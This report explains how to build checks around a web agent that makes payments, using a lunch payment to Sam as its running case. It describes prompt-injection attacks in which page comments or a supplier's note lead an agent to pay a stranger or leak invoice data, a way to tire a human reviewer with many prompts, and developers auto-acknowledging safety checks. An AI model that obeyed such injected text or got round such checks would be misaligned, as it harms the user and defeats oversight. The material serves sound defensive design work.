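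On WebDecept, Veer lowered the share of tasks completed by any means from 47.6% to 41.0%. For two of the benchmark's seven tricks, a fake continuation page and a cart price that changes, there is no defined way to finish the task safely, so stopping was the right outcome. On the other five tricks, completion rose from 50.2% to 57.3%.

Veer's judgements still come from a model that reads the page. The benchmarks contained deceptive designs, but they don't show how Veer would handle text an attacker wrote to mislead it. Veer can't detect an effect that leaves no trace on the page, such as a fee the server adds after the click. Its corrections need checking too, because six of the 42 were clicks on a save control, which are committing actions. A layer should apply the same site and request limits to Veer's clicks as to the agent's.

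### When the page changes between the look and the click

An agent reads the page, spends several seconds choosing an action and then acts on whatever the page has become. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, or TOCTOU. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, define it for web agents. Let s₁ be the state of the page when the agent looks, s₂ its state when the browser acts, and Bind(a, s) the element or value that action a refers to in state s. The agent is vulnerable when

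**s₁ ≠ s₂ and Bind(a, s₁) ≠ Bind(a, s₂).**

If the form shows "Pay $15" when the agent looks and "Pay $50" when it clicks, the action is the same but its meaning has changed. This can happen without an injection. For example, on the Forbes homepage, an advert that loaded late covered part of the area the agent meant to click.

The researchers tested ten open-source agents on nine pages they built and five live websites. The cases covered three kinds of change:

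- An element moves or something covers it, as when a subscription pop-up appears over a link.
- A value changes. In one case, the agent was to buy a ticket only if it cost $600 or less, and the price rose from $500 to $700 while the agent was planning.
- Something expires, such as a one-time password.

Seven agents failed all 14 cases. The other three, Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser Use, select page elements instead of clicking at coordinates, and they handled all five cases of moved or covered elements. They failed the other nine because selecting the right button doesn't ensure that the price next to it is correct. The tests on live sites mostly involved rotating adverts and out-of-date stock or cryptocurrency prices, so they don't show that agents made bad purchases there.

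Jiang and colleagues then added a check to OpenAI's sample agent. As soon as the agent reads the page, the browser starts recording changes to the page's elements, text, important attributes and layout. Just before the click, the software checks the record. If there are any changes, it cancels the click and alerts the user; otherwise the click goes ahead.

Without the check, the agent failed every case, even when a prompt warned it about page changes. It had no failures in ten runs of each case once the check was added. The check took less than 0.05 seconds per step, while the model typically took 5 to 15 seconds to choose an action.

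A gap of about 0.13 seconds remains between the final check and the click. An attacker can try to change the page in that gap but doesn't know exactly when it will come. If planning times are spread evenly over d seconds and the gap lasts w seconds, the best-timed change has a w/d chance of landing in the gap. For planning times between 10 and 15 seconds, that chance is 0.13/5, or 2.6%. In practice, the attack succeeded in 2 of 1,000 trials when the page always changed at the same moment, and in 3 of 1,000 when the moment was random.

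The check also misses some changes. It monitors embedded frames only if they share the page's origin, but many shops put the card form in a frame from a payment company. It can't detect a price that changes on the server while the page stays the same. It will also interrupt the user over changes that don't matter, because many pages refresh adverts or other content all the time.

A payment layer could reduce these interruptions by comparing only the payee, the amount, the button and the address the form submits to. It would also have to confirm that nothing covers the button. This narrower check would miss changes elsewhere on the page, such as a new box that adds a tip.

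Closing the gap completely would take help from browser makers. Jiang and colleagues suggest letting an agent submit a click together with conditions, such as which button it should hit. The browser would check the conditions and click in a single step, or block the click if they weren't met. Browsers don't currently offer this.

### What each check would catch in Sam's case

The table applies the four kinds of check to Sam's payment. The answers are inferred from how the checks work, because no study has tested them side by side.

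| Problem | Critic without page access | Injection detector | Veer | Change check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A comment leads the agent to pay the stranger | Yes, if the description names the payee | Only if it recognises the wording | Probably, since the user did not authorise this payee | No |
| A hidden field sends the money to another account | Only if the description includes that field | Unlikely, as there is no instruction | No, if nothing on the page reveals it | No, if the field was there from the start |
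| A pre-ticked box adds a $3 tip | Only if the description gives the total | No | Yes | No |
| The amount changes from $15 to $50 while the agent is planning | Only if the description uses the new amount | No | Only if it reads the new amount | Yes |
| The transcript says "fifty" when the user said "fifteen" | No | No | No | No |

Nothing in the last row works because none of the four checks can tell that the recorded command is wrong.

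Only the change check is entirely a fixed rule. It misses anything it doesn't monitor, but it doesn't depend on a judgement of what the user meant. The critic and the detector are models, which can flag acceptable actions and miss unacceptable ones. Veer uses code to enforce the order of its steps and to check that entries quote the request, but a model decides what an action would do and whether the user authorised it. CaMeL's policy is also a fixed rule, but the values it checks may come from a model that has misread them.

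For a payment, comparing the outgoing request exactly with the stored command would also catch the hidden field, if the request identifies the account and the layer already has Sam's account details. The critic is more useful where no exact comparison exists, such as when checking whether the text of an email fits what the user asked for.

The order of the checks matters because models take time to run. The detector can run while the agent is planning, but the critic and Veer have to wait for a proposed action. If the change check finished before they did, the page could change while they were running. The change check should therefore record changes from the moment the agent reads the page and return its result last, after the user has approved the payment, since the user may take minutes to reply.

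## What a confirmation must show

If the agent mishears "fifteen" as "fifty", the automatic checks all compare the payment with the wrong amount. The user can still stop the payment, but only if the confirmation shows $50.

Many confirmations can't guarantee that the browser will carry out the action the user approved. The easiest sources for a description of the action are the model's own summary and the label on the button, and either can be misleading. For example, a model that has followed the stranger's comment may describe the payment as "Send Sam lunch money".

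*The Verifiable Action Card* represents what an ordinary confirmation shows the user as σ = f(ℓ, m), where ℓ is the button's label and m is text from the model. An attacker who can write on the page can influence both, and both can stay the same when the payee changes. The paper instead proposes σ = g(θ(a), I), where θ(a) stands for the real details of action a and I for the user's instruction. The attacker can still put a false payee in the form, but the user will then see it.

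### How the card works

Ordinary code fills in the card from the form that the browser is about to submit. For a payment, the process has six steps:

1. The agent proposes to click a button. The code finds the form around the button and decides from its structure whether the click would commit anything.
2. The code reads the address to which the form will send its data. If the form gives none, it uses the address in the link or, failing that, the page's own.
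3. It goes through every field that contains a value, including hidden ones. It takes the recipient from a field with a name such as "to", "payee" or "IBAN", or from any field that holds an email address. It takes the amount from a field with a name such as "amount" or "total".
4. It compares these values with the user's instruction. It marks the action as high-risk if the user never mentioned the outside recipient or the amount, or never asked for a committing action at all, as when the task was to summarise some reviews.
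5. The browser shows the card in its own interface, where the page's code can't cover it, restyle it or push details out of view. "Deny" is the most prominent button. A high-risk action also gets a warning, while an action whose details all come from the user needs only a single tap.
6. If the user approves, the code records the recipient and the amount. It reads them again as the request leaves the browser, and if either has changed, it cancels the request and shows a new card.

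The last step detects a page that shows Sam Patel's account until the user approves, then switches to the stranger's account on submission.

No model takes part in any of these steps, so the card adds almost no delay beyond the time the user takes to answer.

### The card in Sam's case

Suppose the user has already told the agent which Sam to pay, and the layer has stored the payee's account from the user's contacts. The algorithm then reduces to three rules:

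- If the payee or amount in the form differs from the stored command, show the card with a warning.
- If both match, show the card and ask for one tap.
- When the request leaves the browser, cancel it if the payee or amount differs from what the user approved.

| What happens | Values on the card | Type of card | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent fills in the form correctly | Sam Patel, $15 | One tap | The payment goes through |
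| A comment leads the agent to enter the stranger's account | The stranger's account, $15 | Warning | The user can refuse |
| The page changes the payee after the user approves | Sam Patel, $15 | One tap | The code cancels the request |
| The agent mishears "fifteen" as "fifty" | Sam Patel, $50 | One tap | The payment goes through unless the user notices |

In the last row, the code requires only the lightest kind of approval because the payment matches the $50 in the stored command. But this is the one case in the table that only the user can catch, so a layer that takes spoken commands should make the amount the largest text on every payment card, including those without a warning.

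The published design compares the form with the user's words instead of a stored account. It accepts a recipient only if the instruction contains the address or its domain. If the user asked to email Sarah, a looser rule would accept an attacker's address that begins with "sarah". But "send fifteen dollars to Sam" contains no address, so the stricter rule would warn about the right Sam too. Checking the form against the account in the contact list avoids both problems. The layer also has to treat "fifteen" and "15.00" as the same amount and distinguish 15.00 from 1500.

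The algorithm as printed has other gaps that a developer should close. It keeps only one recipient, so when two fields match, the later one replaces the earlier. A form with the stranger's account in a hidden "to" field and Sam's in a later "payee" field would produce a card that names Sam. The algorithm also accepts a quantity field as an amount, so an order for one $400 phone could appear on the card as an amount of 1. If a site gives its payee field an unexpected name, the algorithm finds no recipient to warn about. The layer should show every value that might be a payee or an amount, and treat a payment with no identifiable payee as high-risk.

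Other committing actions need different details on the card. The table suggests what to show for some common ones.

| Action | What the card should show |
|---|---|
| Sending an email | Every recipient, including blind copies, the attachments and the full text |
| Buying something | The seller, the item, the total with fees, the delivery address and whether the charge repeats |
| Deleting | The number of items, some of their names and whether the user can restore them |
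| Granting access | Who receives it, to which account, how much they can do and for how long |

### How the card performed

The researchers built the card into a working browser agent and ran it with five models. Attacks succeeded in 78% of runs when nothing paused the agent, 72% when an ordinary confirmation repeated the button's label, and 0% with the card. The agents completed 80% of legitimate tasks without a pause, 77% with the ordinary confirmation, and 78% with the card, which caused no false blocks.

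However, the users were simulated. With the ordinary confirmation, the simulated user refused only if the description contained one of five words, such as "delete" or "pay", that did not appear in the instruction. With the card, the simulated user refused whenever there was a warning and approved everything else. The 0% therefore means that the code either flagged or cancelled every malicious action the agents attempted. Software that blocked all flagged actions without asking the user would have scored the same.

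The paper attributes the whole difference between 72% and 0% to the more accurate description. But the two simulated users also followed different rules, so the experiment can't separate the effect of accurate details from that of the warning.

The legitimate tasks were also easy to recognise. They either involved no outside recipient or had instructions that gave the recipient and amount, so the code had nothing to flag. Requests that omit these details would probably cause more needless warnings.

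The paper is also inconsistent about the number of test scenarios. Its methods section describes 24 (13 attacks and 11 legitimate tasks), but its discussion of validity refers to ten. Three of the five models ran only some of the scenarios.

Language models can also act as approvers. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) found that cards written by trusted code raised the share of attacks that 15 models caught from 30% to 98%.

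### The payment rule that ties a code to a payee and an amount

European banks already have to tie approvals to particular payments. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) calls this dynamic linking. It applies when a bank must authenticate the payer of an online payment with at least two independent proofs, such as a password and a phone. The bank then has to meet four requirements:

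- The payer knows the amount and the payee.
- The authentication code is specific to that amount and that payee.
- The bank accepts the code only for the amount and payee to which the payer agreed.
- Any change to either makes the code invalid.

The bank must also protect the details on the payer's screen from tampering, and it can accept each code only once.

The payer's device can calculate such a code as c = F(k, payee, amount, n), where k is a secret key it shares with the bank, n is a number used only once, and F is a function whose result nobody can predict without the key. Before the bank sends the money, it repeats the calculation with the payee and amount in the payment order. If someone has replaced Sam's account with the stranger's, the results differ and the bank refuses the payment.

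The regulation does not prescribe this method. The European Banking Authority's *Definition of payee for dynamic linking* confirms that banks may calculate the code from part of the account number, or leave the number out, as long as they meet all four requirements. A bank could meet them by keeping its own record of which payment each code belongs to.

The EU is replacing its payment rules, but a compromise text from the Council of the EU still requires authentication for remote payments to link the transaction to a specific amount and payee. Berryman (2026) explains in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that the Council adopted its position on October 29, 2026, but Parliament has not voted, so the new regulation is not yet law. According to the law firm William Fry, the new rules will also make payment providers check that the payee's name matches the account identifier and refuse the payment if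 it doesn't.

A validation layer can't rely on the bank to check every payment. Under the current regulation, banks may skip authentication for remote payments of up to €30, provided that the payments since the last authentication total no more than €100 or number no more than five. They may also skip it for payees the customer has listed as trusted. A €15 payment for lunch could therefore go through without an authentication code.

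When the bank does send a code, the link ensures that the payment matches what the payer approved, but the payer may have approved the wrong thing. If the agent enters the stranger's account and the user types in the code without reading the details, the code is valid for a payment to the stranger. The user also needs to receive the code somewhere the agent can't read it.

Batches of payments are another weak point, because the regulation ties the code only to the total and the list of payees. If the user approves $15 for Sam and $50 for a plumber, swapping the two amounts changes neither the total nor the payees. The layer should list the amount for each payee on its own card and check each amount at dispatch.

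It is less clear how the rule applies when an agent starts the payment. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* asks whether the bank is authenticating the consumer or the agent's delegated authority. The law firm Osborne Clarke expects disputes to depend on whether the user authorised the specific payee, amount and timing, and on what evidence exists. A layer should therefore save the confirmation card as the user saw it, the time of the approval and the request that left the browser.

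The layer can apply the linking rule to its other approvals. An approval to pay Sam might cover one payment of $15 to one account on one site and expire after two minutes. It would become void if any of these details changed or once it was used. The agent must not be able to click "Approve" itself, so the card should appear in a window or on a device that the agent doesn't control.

### Why accurate details are not enough

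Accurate details help only if the user reads them and notices what is wrong. In *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization*, AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues (2008) studied a bank security method in which customers approve each transaction through a separate channel. Participants used a code sent by text message to approve transfers in a simulated online bank. In some transfers, the researchers altered the payee's account number, as an attacker might.

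Electronic Payments International's *SMS password security* reports that participants approved 21% of altered transfers when at least five digits had changed and 61% when only one had. The study is old and its text messages were less clear than a good confirmation card would be, but comparing long numbers is no easier now.

The code should therefore compare the account numbers, and the card should show the user a description that is easier to judge than a number, such as "Sam Patel, whom you have paid 19 times." For a stranger's account, the card could show "New payee. You have never paid this account." These descriptions have to come from the user's contacts and payment history, because a stranger can choose any display name.

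### When a harmless last step completes a forbidden task

Sometimes every detail of the final action is correct and the user should still refuse it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. A supplier's note contains an injected instruction, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

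The user has approved this recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. The problem occurred earlier, when the agent put the raw rows into the file. A confirmation card based only on the last action would accurately show the auditor's address and the file name, but nothing in that action would trigger a warning.

Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that keeps track of where data came from. It records what the agent actually reads and writes, and ignores the agent's own account. When the agent makes a new file, the file inherits the sources of everything that went into it. If the agent makes file z′ from files z₁ to zₖ, and L(z) is the set of sources of z, then

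**L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ).**

The raw invoice rows therefore remain among the sources of report.csv, whatever the file is called. Before the agent sends the file, the monitor checks those sources against the user's restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". If the record is incomplete, it returns "unknown" rather than "allowed".

The confirmation shows the user this history. It quotes the original restriction, shows the exact file and recipient, and states that the file contains material from the raw rows and that this action would send it to the auditor. The user can open the recorded steps behind this statement. The confirmation leaves it to the user to decide whether the action breaks the restriction.

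To test this, the researchers gave each of 80 volunteers one of four versions of the confirmation. Each person judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions.

| What the confirmation showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
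| Those details, the user's restriction and a full log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points between the first version and the full log, and by a further 8.3 points when the researchers organised the same facts around the effect. After they adjusted for differences between participants and scenarios, the second reduction was 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The statement of consequences may therefore have helped, but this study can't establish that. It probably saved time compared with reading the log.

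The second row suggests how people might respond to a card that accurately describes only the last action. In that row, people approved 43.3% of unsafe requests, compared with 0% for the simulated users. However, two thirds of the unsafe requests were harmful because of earlier steps, which such a card doesn't show.

The statement of consequences didn't help in the most complicated cases, where the harm depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the statement or the log. A single sentence may leave out too much of the chain.

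The volunteers also knew they were there to judge requests, and half of those requests were unsafe. People who see one bad request in a thousand may pay less attention, particularly once approval fatigue sets in. Every statement the volunteers saw was correct, so Hossain and colleagues did not test whether people would notice a wrong one, which might mislead them more than a bare log would.

In a separate test, the monitor detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. When the software blocked everything the monitor flagged or marked "unknown", one agent's unsafe effects fell from 52 to 6 in 120 runs, while the legitimate tasks it completed fell from 104 to 100. If the layer detects that an action breaks the user's restriction, it should block the action without asking for confirmation. It can then ask the user only about actions it can't classify, and show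 what evidence is missing.

Tracking where data came from is harder for a web agent than for an agent that works with files. A web agent copies data by reading one page and typing into another, so the data passes through the model. A cautious monitor would have to treat whatever the model types as possibly containing anything it has read, and would therefore flag many harmless forms.

Some cumulative effects are much easier to track. If the user sets a $50 limit for the week's lunches, three $20 payments each look acceptable on their own. The layer only has to add them up to show on the third card, "This brings the week's total to $60, which is $10 over your limit."

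### Reading a spoken command back

When the user cannot see a screen, the layer can use a read-back, repeating the values aloud before it acts. The software should build the sentence from the pending form, as it does with the card. If it repeated only the transcript, the user could confirm "fifteen dollars to Sam" while the form still contained the stranger's account. If the model wrote the sentence, it could describe the payment wrongly.

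People are not very good at catching mistakes by ear. *Identifying speech input errors through audio-only interaction* (Hong and Findlater, 2018) describes four studies of which recognition errors listeners miss and whether pauses, a different speed or repetition would help. At an ordinary 200 words per minute, listeners missed about half of the errors.

Nowrin and Vertanen (2024) found something similar in *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors*. They had 48 people record sentences of five to ten words. Google's recogniser transcribed each one, and a synthetic voice read the transcript back once. The participants then decided whether the transcript matched the original sentence and, if not, marked the errors.

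At normal speed, they correctly judged whether a transcript contained an error 80% of the time. Across all the versions tested, they located only 49% of the individual errors: 62% of missing words, 49% of wrong words and 2% of added words.

Slowing down every read-back didn't help. Participants judged 76% of the transcripts correctly, compared with 80% at normal speed. When the voice slowed down only for transcripts in which the recogniser had low confidence, they judged 85% correctly. This was a statistically significant improvement over slowing every read-back, but not over normal speed. Selective slowing added only 7% to the total time.

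The participants found the task easier than their results suggest. At normal speed, 94% agreed that errors were easy to identify. Developers therefore can't assume that a read-back works just because users say they are comfortable with it.

These studies used general sentences, and listeners may do better with a short read-back of only a name and an amount. None of the studies tested payments, numbers read digit by digit or spoken approval, so the advice that follows is inferred from their results and from the recognition errors that other researchers have measured.

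The layer should read back only the values that affect what happens. For the payment to Sam, these are the payee and the amount. It can leave out "for lunch" unless those words go into a message that Sam will see. Other actions may need a date, a destination or the number of items. Each extra detail gives the listener more to check and makes an error easier to miss.

Because "fifteen" and "fifty" sound alike, the layer can read out the digits as well, as in "Fifteen dollars, one five, to Sam Patel", or "Fifty dollars, five zero" if it has misheard. For similar names, it can spell the part that differs or add a fact from the contact list, such as "Sam Patel, the one you paid last Friday". It can also pause before each value and slow down for any recognised with low confidence.

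Listeners rarely notice added words, so the layer should state the scope of an action in numbers. "Delete all old messages?" sounds much like "Delete old messages?", but "This will delete 8,000 messages" makes the extra scope hard to miss.

### Why a bare "yes" is weak

The simplest way to approve an action after the read-back is to say "yes", but the speech recogniser may mishear such a short word or pick it up from someone else. Even a clear "yes" from the user shows only that they agreed to something. They may have been answering someone else in the room, or they may have expected to hear "fifteen" and not noticed that the agent said "fifty".

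A better approval includes details specific to the action, so an unrelated "yes" in the background can't approve it. The layer could prompt the user, "To send it, say the person's surname and the amount." If the user says "Patel, fifteen" while the form contains $50, the code detects the mismatch and repeats the prompt.

This works less well if the layer has just announced the wrong amount, because a distracted user may repeat it. For a large payment, the layer can ask for the amount again before reading it back: "How much should I send to Sam Patel? Please say the digits." The user's answer gives a second reading that the first hasn't influenced. If the recogniser got the amount wrong 5% of the time and its errors were independent, it would be wrong both times only 0.25% of the time. The real figure would be higher because both answers come from the same voice in the same noisy room. Asking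 for digits the second time helps because "one five" and "five zero" are easier to tell apart than the words the recogniser confused.

The rules for refusal should be looser than those for approval. Silence, an unclear answer or any word such as "no", "wait" or "sorry" should stop the payment. After a correction, the layer should read the changed value back. It should also ignore any approval that arrives before the read-back finishes, since the user can't have agreed to values they haven't heard.

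### When to move to a screen

Some confirmations are too complicated for speech. A listener can't go back to an earlier item without asking for a repeat, and a few seconds of audio can't carry a long email or the history behind an invoice file. The layer should send a card to the user's phone or computer in these cases:

- The user has to check more than two or three values, or the exact wording of a message.
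- The payee is new, so the contact list offers no name to compare with the account.
- The user has corrected the same value twice, or the room is too noisy for the recogniser to be confident.
- The read-back would reveal private information to other people in the room.
- The action is severe and hard to undo, such as a large transfer or the deletion of an account.

The agent can leave the email as a draft or the payment form filled in while it waits. If the user never opens the card, the request should expire.

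For a blind user, the card has to work with a screen reader, which lets the user replay each value or hear it one character at a time. Hearing the values read back once doesn't seem to be enough, even for people used to synthetic speech. *Reviewing Speech Input with Audio*, by Hong, Vaing and colleagues, compared blind and sighted listeners. Nowrin and Vertanen report that the blind listeners in that study identified 42% of recognition errors and the sighted listeners 38%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

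A user who is driving shouldn't look at a confirmation card. The layer should hold the payment until the car has stopped, unless the user can approve it safely by voice.

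## When to ask for confirmation, and how often

A confirmation card protects users only if they read it, and people who see too many cards stop reading them. The layer therefore needs responses besides asking, and a rule for choosing which response to use.

### Five possible responses

| Response | What happens | Main weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | The agent acts and the layer logs it | Nobody checks beforehand | Searching the contacts for Sam |
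| Confirm | The agent waits until the user approves a card | The user may approve without reading | Paying Sam Patel $15 |
| Require watching | The agent works only while the user has the page open | The user may be present but not paying attention | Sorting an inbox |
| Hand over | The user carries out the step | It takes the user more effort, and the user can make the mistake instead | Setting a new password |
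| Refuse | The agent declines the task | It also blocks legitimate requests | Selling shares |

The choice depends mainly on how much harm a mistake could do and whether the user could undo it.

### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (January 23, 2025) describes Operator, an early web agent that used three of these responses. Operator asked for confirmation before it finalised actions with outside effects, such as a purchase or an email. On sensitive sites such as email, it ran in "watch mode", which paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the page. It refused some tasks, including banking transactions and share trading.

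OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* adds a fourth response, handing control to the user. The agent did this when a site needed a password or payment details, and it took no screenshots while the user typed them.

The instructions quoted in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison, 2025) required the model to ask the user for confirmation before the final step of any task with external side effects, but not before intermediate steps such as adding an item to a cart.

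OpenAI first ran the model without these safeguards on 100 typical tasks and found 13 errors. The user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were an email to the wrong person, two bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder with the wrong date and a wrong item in a food order. Only the food order was a purchase, so requiring confirmation only for payments would have missed the other four.

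In a test of 607 tasks with the safeguards on, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it. OpenAI says that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%, but does not explain the calculation. The two figures would be about equal if users noticed every mistake that a confirmation showed them, but users are unlikely to do so. A later version of Operator, built on the o3 model, kept the confirmations, watch mode and refusals.

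OpenAI's more recent rules are for developers who build their own agents. OpenAI's *Computer use*, an undated guide that mentions GPT-5.5, sorts actions into three levels:

| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| The user must take over | The final step of changing a password; bypassing a browser's security warning or a paywall |
| Always confirm just before the action | Payments, deletions, messages and posts, changes to access, new software, medical-care actions |
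| Approval in the original request can be enough | Logging in to a site the user named, uploading a file, accepting a browser permission prompt, sending specific data that the user agreed to share |

Under these rules, the agent must show a confirmation card before it pays Sam Patel $15, even if the user has already named the payee and the amount. The guide tells developers to require user confirmation for financial transactions, while Operator refused banking transactions. The guide covers software that other companies run, so this difference doesn't prove that OpenAI has relaxed the rules for its own products.

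Under the guide, the agent should do as much safe work as it can and ask immediately before the risky step. For sensitive data, it has to ask earlier, before typing the data into a form, because a page can send text as soon as someone enters it. The agent may combine several imminent, well-defined actions in one confirmation, but must not include vague future steps.

A newer version, also undated but with examples that use GPT-6.2 Astra, keeps the main principle. OpenAI tells developers to get the user's agreement before the agent buys something, sends data, destroys anything or does anything else that would be hard to undo. It refers them to separate guidance for the details.

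According to OpenAI, when the user doesn't answer, GPT-6 Astra continues with reasonable assumptions where appropriate but waits for the user on important decisions. A validation layer shouldn't let the model decide which decisions are important, and it should treat silence as a refusal, as it does after a read-back.

### Chrome's triggers

In December 2025, Parker described three points at which Chrome's agent involves the user:

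- Before it opens certain sensitive sites, such as those for banking or personal medical information. Chrome checks the address against a fixed list.
- Before it signs in to a site with a password from Google Password Manager.
- Before purchases, payments, messages and other consequential actions. The agent either asks for permission or asks the user to complete the step.

The first trigger doesn't depend on a model's judgement, so a misleading page can't make the agent skip the confirmation. The third is less certain. Parker writes that the agent "will try to pause", and that Google is still improving the agent's ability to recognise such actions.

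One lunch payment could trigger all three prompts. If Sam's payment site is on the list and the user isn't signed in, the user has to respond to separate prompts to open the site, sign in and pay. Only the last prompt can show the payee and the amount, and by then the user has clicked through two others. A developer could combine the first two, since a user who agrees to sign in to a payment site has also agreed to open it.

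### Safety checks that developers receive

When a model proposes an action through OpenAI's computer-use interface, OpenAI can attach a warning called a pending safety check, which includes an identifier, a code for the type of problem and a message. According to *Drive a browser with OpenAI Computer Use*, a guide from Steel, a company that supplies browsers for agents, the action doesn't take effect until the agent developer's software acknowledges the check by returning the identifier.

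The acknowledgement shows that software returned a code, not that a person saw the warning. Steel's starter program acknowledges every check automatically. Steel advises developers to switch this off in production and have a person approve each check, but the checks don't protect anyone who copies the program and forgets that step.

Some developers see the checks mainly as an obstacle. In *Computer tool has unacknowledged safety check*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, someone asks how to make the agent ignore the error and continue. One check in the post had the code "malicious_instructions", so the user may have needed to see it. The post concerns the preview version of the interface, which OpenAI has since replaced. In the newer guide, the sample program stops when a check arrives, and OpenAI tells developers to add an approval step only if their application can handle it.

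An agent may need to ask the user a question even when it returns no safety check. Another forum post, *How to Acknowledge “Confirming action with user” When No pending_safety_checks Are Present?*, describes a model that tried to confirm an action with the user but returned an empty list of checks. The program had no way to pass on the question and got stuck. A layer has to handle both safety checks and the agent's questions, and it still needs its own rule for payments in case neither arrives.

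### The evidence for approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency of people who are asked often to approve without looking. Its most visible form is turning the prompts off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports, mostly about coding agents, in which an agent misused its access to files or had a flaw that would allow it to. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking for confirmation. In 31, a confirmation prompt appeared but didn't show what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows every command in the script.

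A user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Zhong and colleagues explain that users who don't turn prompts off have to answer hundreds of them per session. The reports only partly support this, because they cover cases where something went wrong or someone found a flaw. They don't show what share of users turn prompts off, or how many of those users would have caught the mistake with prompts on.

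*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that 15 of 21 agent products asked for approval while the agent worked. It estimates that a single request to reorganise code can trigger dozens of approval prompts.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that the problem gets worse with time, because someone who mostly approves an agent's work gets less practice at doing that work and becomes less able to spot errors. Their argument draws largely on research into other kinds of automation. None of these three works measures how quickly people's attention to an agent's prompts declines as the number of prompts rises.

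### Why asking about everything can stop fewer mistakes

A confirmation stops a bad action only if the layer shows the action to the user and the user notices the problem. If the layer shows a share s of bad actions and the user catches a share k of those, confirmations stop a share s × k of all bad actions.

Two hypothetical gates each screen 100 bad actions among thousands of good ones. The selective gate prompts the user about only a few actions, and the other prompts the user about every action.

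| | Selective gate | Gate that asks about everything |
|---|---|---|
| Bad actions shown to the user | 80% | 100% |
| Share of those the user catches | 90% | 40% |
| Bad actions stopped | 72 | 40 |
| Bad actions the user never saw | 20 | 0 |
| Bad actions the user approved | 8 | 60 |

The gate that requires confirmation for every action would do better only if the user caught more than 72% of the bad actions despite the extra prompts.

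However, a gate's safety depends on how much damage each action would do, as well as on how many actions are stopped. Suppose the 20 actions that the selective gate doesn't show the user would cost $1,000 each and the other 80 would cost $10 each. Losses under the selective gate would then be $20,080. If the user of the other gate catches 40% of both kinds, losses there would be $12,480. A selective gate is safer only if the actions it leaves out are mostly minor.

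### A model of a tiring reviewer

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates this trade-off. The simulation uses 125 actions by coding agents, of which Turan labelled 83 as dangerous. Fixed rules and a language model give each action a risk score from 0 to 100, and the gate sends every action above a chosen score to a reviewer. The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action after ℓ reviews is

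**r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).**

C is the reviewer's capacity. If C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. The catch rate then falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20% at the 65th, where it stays.

| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions sent for review at the safest setting | Dangerous actions that get through at that setting | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
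|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, asking about everything is less safe than asking about roughly two thirds of the actions.

Turan chose the model's fatigue curve instead of measuring it in people, and the result follows from that choice. Real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh, may tire more slowly than the model assumes, and can recover after a break. Two thirds of the test actions were dangerous, far more than a web agent would normally propose, so a developer shouldn't copy the percentages. The model does show that if attention declines in roughly this way, a layer that asks too often can make the user less safe as well as inconvenience them.

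An attacker could exploit the same weakness by making the agent ask about many harmless actions before the harmful one. Turan simulated this with a capacity of 25. When the gate sent 88% of routine actions for review, adding 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When it sent 26%, the attack had no chance of success with fewer than about 100. An attacker could try this by splitting a web form into many small steps that each need approval. If a task produces far more prompts than usual, the layer should stop and tell the user why instead of showing another card.

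The right threshold also depends on who sets it. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions while playing three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The cautious one considered 45 actions safe and the pragmatic one 87. Although these reviewers were also simulated, the difference illustrates why users may want to adjust how often the agent asks, within limits the developer sets.

### Watching an agent on manipulative pages

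*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied real people, using 16 websites built to resemble shops, social networks and video services. Each site had one dark pattern, such as a pre-ticked box or a sign-up form that looked compulsory but wasn't.

In the first test, six agents ran without supervision. Operator did best, avoiding 11 of the tricks and pausing to ask the user about the other five. None of the four agents that ran on general-purpose models in the Browser Use framework paused to protect the user. Agents often avoided tricks without using any judgement. One got past an emotional sales pitch only because it picked the first reasonably priced item. Noticing a trick didn't always help either. Two agents saw that a box for sharing data was already ticked and left it ticked.

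The researchers then recruited 22 people. Each did eight of the tasks alone and oversaw Operator on the other eight by watching recordings. Participants could pause the video or skip the task if they disagreed with the agent. Letting the video continue counted as approval.

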